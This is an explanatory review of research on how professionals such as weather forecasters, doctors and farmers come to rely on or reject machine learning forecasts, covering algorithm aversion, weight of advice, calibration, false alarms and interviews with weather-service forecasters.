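# How practitioners come to trust or distrust machine learning forecasts in high-stakes work

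## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

Machine learning forecasts are predictions from computer models that have learned patterns in past data. Some give a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the yield of a maize field. Others give the chance of an event, such as a hospital patient having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most people who receive these forecasts did not build the models. Weather forecasters, farmers, crop analysts and doctors form their own views, often from evidence the model lacks, and they are responsible for the decision. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied for several decades how far such people follow a machine and how far they should.

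A forecaster at a national weather service might expect 20 millimetres of rain over a river basin tomorrow, while a machine learning model predicts 50. The model's prediction is part of the forecaster's guidance, which is any model output a forecaster consults before issuing a forecast. If the service warns of flooding at 40 millimetres or more, and the forecaster keeps to 20 when the model is right, people downstream will get no warning.

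Trust is the belief that a forecast or adviser will serve one well in a situation where being wrong has serious consequences. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, which may be to follow it, adjust towards it or set it aside. The two can differ. A forecaster who trusts a model may still keep their own estimate after seeing dry air on a weather balloon sounding that the model did not have. Another who doubts the model may follow it and issue a flood warning, because a needless warning does less harm than a missed flood.

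### Two classic accounts

The usual terms for getting reliance wrong predate today's AI and come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means voluntarily switching a machine on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. When an event is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it.

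Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, gave an example of each of the two main failures, relying on automation too much and relying on it too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

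They proposed a model in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour independently of trust. They therefore conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

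Lee and See also grouped the grounds on which people trust a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, especially how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present task. The forecaster with the 50-millimetre model may know that it beat older guidance last winter and that its developers designed it for whole continents rather than one small basin, but have no idea how it turns pressure maps into rainfall forecasts. Users of many machine learning models can learn a good deal about performance but little about process. This matters because, in the research that Lee and See reviewed, trust with a single basis tended to be volatile, while trust with several held up better.

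Trust can also be too general. A forecaster who trusts a model on temperature but doubts it on thunderstorms will use it better than one who trusts it across the board. People who are generally ready to trust are not necessarily gullible. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others. This is a single result, and it surprised the researchers, but it counts against the idea that choosing suspicious people would fix overreliance.

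### Right advice, wrong advice

Whether reliance was appropriate depends on the advice. With only two possibilities on each side, four things can happen.

| | The person follows the advice | The person sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, leads to overreliance. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err, and it leads to underreliance.

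The table is flawed because it ignores what the person would have done alone. Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray and sees no fracture, the model also reports none, and there is one. The table counts this as overreliance, yet the doctor would have made the same mistake without the model. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this simple version and another ten used a stricter one that takes the person's first answer into account. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The stricter version includes only the four in which exactly one of the first answer and the advice was right.

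On the stricter reading, overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement. These definitions are better for finding out what the advice changed, but using them requires researchers to record each person's initial answer before showing the advice.

Researchers need to score responses to right and wrong advice separately. A person who accepts everything from a model that is right 85% of the time will rely on it "appropriately" in 85% of cases and never catch an error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, scored the two separately. Adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0% of cases without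 explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment gave no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

### How far people move

Rainfall, crop yields and other quantities rarely leave a forecaster with a plain choice between following and refusing. People move part of the way. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

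If the forecaster started at 20 millimetres, saw the model's forecast of 50 and settled on 29, the weight is (29 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the forecaster adopted it fully. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. In that case, there is no way to tell from the estimates whether the forecaster relied on the advice.

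A weight of 0.3 is close to the usual result in experiments. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Only the description independently predicted the overall weight; age, gender and culture did not. So how much users rely on a model depends a great deal on what they hear about it before they see it work.

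Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the forecaster and the model are. If neither tends to lean high or low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is h² / (h² + m²), where h is the typical size of the human's error and m that of the model's. When the two are equally accurate, this gives 0.5, a plain average. If the forecaster is typically off by 20 millimetres and the model by 10, the weight should be 400 / 500 = 0.8. The final estimate is then 44 instead of 29, and the service issues a flood warning. At 29, the forecaster has taken some of the advice, but the service makes the same decision it would have made without the model.

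An average of this measure can hide how people actually use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it completely the other three also has a mean weight of 0.3, without ever compromising. An earlier study of human advice had found such a mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues then had 89 people estimate the proportion of blue and orange pixels in a display, showing them a machine's recommendation and the true answer after each round, and most people simply averaged. That pattern may not hold among hurricane forecasters, for example, and their mean weight alone would not show whether it does.

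### Why being better on average does not settle the matter

Choosing case by case between a doctor and a model can give better results than always following the more accurate one. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the model in 85%, and that their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases, so at least one is right in 97%. Always following the model gives 85% accuracy. The other 12 percentage points are cases in which the doctor is right and the model is wrong, and gaining all of them requires knowing when to follow the doctor instead.

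It is harder than it sounds for a doctor using a model to do better than the model alone. The two disagree in 29 of every 100 cases, and the model is right in 17 of these and the doctor in 12. If the doctor settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the final decisions would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the model alone. To beat the model, the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 59% of disagreements (17 out of 29).

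It is also optimistic to assume that the doctor's and the model's errors are independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give the chance that both are wrong when errors correlate as the product of the two error rates plus the correlation times √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) in this example. With a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in about 8.7% of cases, and the ceiling on their combined accuracy falls from 97% to about 91%. The doctor then has to choose correctly in about 64% of disagreements to match the model's accuracy.

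In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 questions on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. That figure would have been about 87% if the errors had been independent, but they correlated at 0.41. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

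Doctors may also be able to catch some of a model's errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors with five language models of the 2024 generation on 2,133 written cases. When the correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list of five, individual doctors named it 30 to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Those doctors hadn't seen the model's list, however, and advice can make people's judgments less independent. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, committees working unaided were right on 36.7% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three candidate answers from an AI assistant. This comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

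### Calibrated forecasts

Accurate confidence estimates from the model could help a user decide whether to follow it or their own judgment. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose the model in the doctor's example is 97% sure in two thirds of cases and 61% sure in the rest, and both figures are accurate. Its average accuracy is still 85%. If the doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups, following the model in the confident cases and the doctor in the others gives about 91% accuracy, without requiring special insight into any single patient.

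Meteorologists have measured forecast quality for longer than people in most fields. They call the systematic comparison of past forecasts with what happened "verification". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that it had already been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

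Unlike calibration, the score also reflects how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts are useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says "90%" on 20 days, of which 18 are wet, and "15%" on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and gets a better score of 0.12. Skill is the percentage reduction in error relative to a simple baseline, which is 43% here if the baseline is the constant 30% forecast.

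Weather centres also draw reliability diagrams, which compare forecast probabilities with the actual chance of the event, according to the UK's Met Office. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' user guide, *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, advises readers to be wary of overstating signals that have been unreliable in the past. Few other professions give their users similar information. Stated confidence also doesn't always separate good answers from bad ones. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a right answer from one model carried higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, and for another model 68%, where chance would give 50%.

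### What interviews, logs and experiments can show

Interviews and surveys are the only direct way to learn why somebody trusts a model, including what they had heard about it, which failure they remember, and whether they think it suits their district or patients. But the answers predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated themselves as more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Love and colleagues cite other experiments in which stated trust and behaviour differed so much that one team called it a "trust reliance paradox".

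People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it for ordinary reasons. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload, which can lead people to use a system they have doubts about. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people's certainty about their first answer and their trust in the advice together predicted how much of it they took. A doctor who is very sure of their own judgment may therefore ignore a model they would praise in a questionnaire.

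Usage logs record behaviour in real work, where decisions have consequences. They can show whether a nurse opened an alert, how long a radiologist looked at a marked scan, or how far a weather service's official forecast departed from the model guidance. They usually don't show what the person thought before seeing the model's output. If the model and the official forecast both give 50 millimetres, the forecaster may have copied the model or reached the same figure independently. Ibrahim and colleagues object to simple agreement as a measure for this reason, and suggest also tracking whether users check the output, for example by clicking through to sources. Frequent reliance with little checking is a warning sign even when the answers happen to be right.

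Experiments can supply the missing information. The researcher records a first answer, shows the advice, records the final answer and knows the truth, which is enough to fill in all eight combinations. By planting errors, the researcher can also measure how often people catch them. But experiments are less realistic than observing people at work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. Results from a crowd worker judging product reviews may not apply to a forecaster with twenty years on the job.

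Most experiments also don't tell participants whether they were right, which weather forecasters find out every day. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 74 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined those studies and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Results leaned positive in those ten and negative in the rest, but the evidence for a difference was tentative, and no study had deliberately varied feedback. The poor average result may therefore describe people who never had a chance to learn when the AI was good.

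None of these methods shows by itself whether the advice left anyone better off. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who got the advice with people who did not, ideally in a trial that assigns the forecasts at random and then measures harvests, deaths or missed tumours. Such a trial can show that a forecast helped on average without showing which users relied on it or whether they had good reasons to.

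## How people react after seeing a forecast fail

Anyone who uses a forecasting model for long enough will see it get something wrong. Some people then abandon a model that is still more accurate than they are. Psychologists have studied this mainly with students and online workers, who had little at stake beyond a small bonus. Other evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline, farmers after failed seasonal forecasts, and people who live with tornado warnings.

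### Seeing the model err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's percentile from the same facts.

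The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups for a practice stage covering 15 students. One group saw the model's predictions and the true results. Another made their own predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Every participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their pay for all ten of the next students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

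The model was better than the participants, though not very good. Its average error in the practice stage was 23 percentiles, against 27 for the people who practised alongside it. About 64% of those who had not seen the model perform tied their pay to its forecasts, compared with about 23% of those who had seen both the model and themselves perform. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38.

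People also used the model less after seeing its results when it outperformed them by a much wider margin. In two of the experiments, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Use of the model also fell when the alternative was an earlier participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

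Across the five experiments, 83% of people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

Participants' answers about confidence suggest why. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human err clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's errors were larger. People also started with expectations that were far too high. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got 2.

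It was reasonable for people to think less of the model after seeing its results, but they were wrong to switch to the human forecaster, who was worse. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

All of these experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, which few professionals face. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) gave some participants a little control in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and the researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or rely on their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

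The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In another experiment, 47% of people chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. A two-percentile adjustment makes little difference when the typical error is almost nine times as large.

Those participants had read about the model's errors but had not yet seen any. A further experiment tested how people reacted once they had. In the first round, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only the people who had been unable to make changes became clearly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly better. When everyone chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the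 forecasts chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

In that second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average. The average error was 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. The comparison is rough because people picked their own method, but it suggests that small adjustments did little for accuracy and that the benefit came from getting people to keep using the model.

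A strict limit on changes to a forecast would suit some jobs badly. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors but their small ones did not help. Similarly, a weather forecaster with fresh observations may have good reason to make a large change on a few days but no reason to make small changes on the rest.

### When people prefer the algorithm

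Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise. The advice was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people.

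The same thing happened with forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of how much one person would like another on a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

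Both teams found that people are willing to use an algorithm they have not yet seen make a mistake, so their experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nobody in the experiments by Logg and colleagues saw the algorithm fail. In those by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

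Expertise also affected how people used advice. Seventy professionals in US national security and 301 laypeople estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a set date. Laypeople relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals relied little on any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had algorithmic advice.

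The professionals resemble the doctors and weather forecasters who use models at work more closely than online workers do, but the evidence is thin because it comes from three forecasts. For one of them, the advice was a 12% chance of an event that then happened. The professionals also had no track record to judge the algorithm by, so some of their caution was reasonable.

Professionals may also override an algorithm to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker whose forecasts affect how skilled others think the worker is. Skilled workers have good information of their own, so they disagree with the algorithm more often. Less skilled workers would reveal their lack of skill if they always followed it, so they sometimes override it even though they know it is more accurate. The paper cites a study of judges in which 90% did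 worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. If reputation is the cause, more evidence of the algorithm's accuracy won't change workers' behavior much, because they already believe it is accurate.

### Which results have held up

Experiments have repeatedly found that people are more willing to use a forecast they can adjust. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not change them. Average errors were also lower, at 110 bikes compared with 128. An earlier experiment, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found the same effect, and also found that letting people influence the algorithm's inputs was less effective at persuading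 them to use it than letting them change its output.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other factors. The graphs had no clear effect. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The experiment was too small to detect a slight benefit, and participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

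The effect of seeing errors depends on how researchers measure it. In some earlier experiments, people turned away from algorithms after learning the outcomes, while in others, which used time series such as past sales, they moved towards them. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, traced the conflict to the questions participants answered. The time-series studies measured how far people adjusted towards advice, while the others made them choose between the algorithm and a human. When Harvey and De Baets used a choice with time series, the results no longer conflicted. This is encouraging for professions that weigh a model's output alongside other evidence, since they rarely have to choose between the two.

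In their second experiment, showing people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could remove the effect of feedback. Participants in the original experiments had to work out which forecaster was more accurate from a string of individual errors. Regular verification gives users this comparison and shows the latest mistake alongside all the other results.

The evidence for a general dislike of algorithms is weaker. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. It varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in predicting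 a product's sales. A rainfall forecast fits that description better than a diagnosis does. Both analyses cover attitudes to AI in general, and neither average isolates how people react after a failure.

People still often underuse AI advice even when they have no general dislike of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with people at the US Military Academy and members of the public, both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system about 45% of the time and accepted wrong advice less often. These figures come from easier rounds in which people could check the answer by eye, which made wrong advice easier to spot. The balance between the two errors could be different on harder tasks.

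### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a model's errors in real work. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a model has given them a risk score based on county records. A technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so for some calls the staff saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

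The staff's decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were paying some attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, which probably helped them notice when a score did not match the case.

Unlike the participants in the laboratory study, the staff responded to individual bad scores and kept using the tool, which is much closer to appropriate reliance than abandoning it would have been. However, the study does not show how they would have reacted to an announcement that the system had been faulty for months. It also relies on records of ordinary decisions, so the calls with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

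### Failed seasonal forecasts in Brazil and Zimbabwe

Farmers have fewer chances to tell good forecasts from bad because a seasonal forecast covers months of rain and arrives only once or twice a year. It may also determine what a family plants. The forecasts in Brazil and Zimbabwe came from climate science rather than machine learning, but the people who received them also had to decide how much to rely on them.

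Lemos, Finan and colleagues (2002), in *The Use of Seasonal Climate Forecasting in Policymaking*, described how the government of Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, enthusiastically adopted seasonal forecasts in the early 1990s after its meteorological agency, FUNCEME, had warned of a drought. Officials used the agency's advice to decide when to release seed to small farmers, and presented forecasts to the public with more certainty than the science supported. When later seasons differed from the forecasts, the agency lost credibility with farmers. Many farmers were too poor to do much with a forecast in any case.

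The farmers had little say in how officials used the forecasts. A farmer who thought the agency was wrong could ignore it, but could not plant government seed that was still in the warehouse. Dietvorst and colleagues put people in a similar but milder position by making them use a model unchanged. In both cases, a failure damaged confidence.

Farmers in Zimbabwe misunderstood a rainfall forecast for the 1997–98 season and concluded that it had been wrong. A very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, had developed in 1997, and regional forecasters said poor rains were more likely than usual. By the time this reached farmers, many heard it as a prediction of drought. Much of the country then had roughly normal rain.

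Patt and Gwata (2002), in *Effective Seasonal Climate Forecast Applications*, treated the loss of credibility after a failed forecast as one of six obstacles to farmers' use of forecasts. The others included too little local detail and too few choices that a farmer could act on. They argued that forecasters should explain the probabilities and keep returning to the same communities, so that people could judge the forecasts over several seasons.

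Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) later tested part of this advice. Farmers who attended short workshops on the forecasts were more likely to use them than farmers who heard about them in other ways, and those who changed their methods in response to the forecasts reported better harvests. The farmers chose whether to change, so some of the gain may be because better farmers were more likely to do so. Still, the failure of 1997–98 had not permanently stopped Zimbabwean farmers from using forecasts.

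Neither the Ceará account nor the 1997–98 Zimbabwe account measured each farmer's trust before and after the failure, or compared these farmers with others who had received no forecast, so they can't separate the effect of the error from the effects of overselling, poverty or distrust of government. In both places, though, people had expected more certainty than the forecasts could offer, as had the participants in the airline experiment.

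### False alarms

Forecasters can fail to warn of a dangerous event (a miss) or warn of one that doesn't happen (a false alarm). They can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If they warn of a flood at a 20% chance instead of 50%, they will miss fewer floods but issue more false alarms. Many fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms.

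In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads. They faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature dropped below freezing. When a decision aid gave many false alarms, people trusted it less, followed its advice less often and made worse decisions. A slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. When the aid also gave the probability of freezing, people followed its advice more often and made better decisions.

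Showing the probability helps people see that a false alarm can follow from good advice. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. At a 25% chance, salting is the right decision every night, even though three out of four nights will stay above freezing. People who see only the word "salt" will count those three nights as failures, but showing them the 25% can help them understand why the advice was sensible.

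Evidence from tornadoes is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries where recent warnings had more often been false alarms. A cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but casualty records don't show who ignored a warning or why.

Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked residents about tornado warnings. People who thought false alarms or missed tornadoes were common trusted the US National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to the next warning. Because misses also reduce trust, a weather service that cut its false alarms by missing more tornadoes might gain nothing.

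Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found much less reason to worry about false alarms. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About 75% of tornado warnings in the country are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual false alarm rate in their county, and that rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Although the sheltering behaviour was self-reported, the results suggest that many residents do not keep track of false alarms, perhaps because a warning does not feel false when a violent storm arrives without a tornado.

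The laboratory participants saw every result in quick succession, so they would have found it hard not to notice how often the forecasts failed. Nurses who receive several sepsis alerts in a shift are closer to that situation than households that get a few tornado warnings a year.

### How much one miss should count

Losing some trust after an error is rational. How much depends first on the forecaster's record. Suppose a user knows only how often a forecaster has been right, and began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the next forecast will be right:

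(number right + 1) / (number of forecasts + 2)

A forecaster who has been right 90 times out of 100 has an estimated 91/102 chance, or 89.2%, of being right next time. One more miss lowers it to 91/103, or 88.3%. For a newcomer who has been right 9 times out of 10, a miss lowers the estimate from 10/12, or 83.3%, to 10/13, or 76.9%. The same miss therefore lowers the newcomer's estimate by 6.4 percentage points and the established forecaster's by 0.9.

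A meteorologist who checks a model daily will have 100 results in just over three months, while a farmer who receives one seasonal forecast a year will have only ten after a decade. It may therefore be reasonable for the farmer to trust a forecast much less after one bad season, but probably not for the meteorologist to do so after one bad day.

How much a failed forecast should reduce trust also depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a farmer is 80% sure that a forecasting service has real skill, and thinks that otherwise its forecasts are worthless. One season in three is dry. The service gives a 50% chance of a dry season, and the season is not dry. The chance of that result was 50% if the service is skilled and 67% if it is worthless. The farmer's odds that the service is skilled should therefore fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.50/0.67, or 3 to 1, which lowers the farmer's belief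 from 80% to 75%.

Suppose instead that the farmer heard only that drought was coming, and took this to mean a 95% chance. On that reading, a skilled service gave just a 5% chance of a season that was not dry. The new odds are 4 × 0.05/0.67, or 0.3 to 1, so the farmer's belief that the service is skilled falls to 23%. The farmer has reasoned correctly from what they heard. Most of the lost trust comes from how somebody passed on the forecast, which is one explanation for what happened in Zimbabwe.

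Both calculations assume that the forecaster stays the same and that misses are independent of one another. Sometimes a failure has a cause that will recur, such as the miscalculated inputs at the Allegheny hotline. A user who discovers such a fault should sharply lower their trust in every forecast it affects, however good the overall record, but need not trust the others less. A change of model also weakens the evidence from past results. When a weather service replaces a system that its forecasters have checked for twenty years, much of what they learned about the old system's mistakes may no longer apply, and they must judge the new one on a short record.

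## Weather-service forecasters judging new AI models

Weather-service forecasters have spent decades learning the typical errors of models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Since 2025, several services have also given them global models trained on past weather data.

### Guidance during a shift

When severe storms are possible, a forecaster looks at radar, satellite images and weather balloon measurements, and then at several models. The forecaster checks which models have been right that day, where they disagree, and whether each one's forecast for the afternoon has changed since its last run. They then decide what is most likely to happen and whether to warn the public. In the US National Weather Service (NWS), only forecasters can issue warnings.

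Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service (NWS) forecasters about their work and about two experimental models. One said that experienced forecasters build a mental library of which models do best in which situations. Another preferred one model because they knew its weaknesses well enough to correct for them. Several received far more guidance than they had time to read, and one described going back after a storm to see whether a tool they had skipped would have helped.

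Some meteorologists have long worried that forecasters would stop judging computer guidance for themselves. In 1977, as that guidance was improving, Leonard Snellman of the NWS warned that forecasters were giving up their own analysis and simply passing on what the computer produced, which he called "meteorological cancer". Such a forecaster would follow bad guidance along with good, and might eventually lose the skill to tell them apart. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors who use AI. Better models make the problem harder to notice, because a forecaster who copies a good model will be right on most days.

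### Rating two unfamiliar models

Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters online between October 2021 and May 2022. Each came from a different office, and their median experience was 16 years. Seven reviewed a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that gave the chance of hail at least 2.5 centimetres across. The other nine reviewed a neural network that gave the chances of a supercell (a rotating storm that can bring large hail and tornadoes), a line of storms, or something disorganised. Both models made forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, and both were new to the forecasters.

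Each forecaster read a slide of background information and rated the model's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then read six more pieces of information, thinking aloud, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or did not affect the model's trustworthiness. They then rated the model again.

The initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who reviewed the hail model declined to give an initial rating because they felt they knew too little about it. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

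| Information | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who the developers were | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
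| Use with a second weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The published counts for training add up to 14 rather than 16. The one forecaster whose trust fell at that point wanted a set with more past storms, covering a longer period.

Forecasters disagreed most about the information on a second weather model. The developers had trained the storm-type network on output from one physics-based model and applied it to output from another. Two forecasters thought less of the network for this. Their concern was reasonable, since a network may learn the peculiarities of the model that supplied its training data. Others knew the second model well and thought the network's results made sense alongside it.

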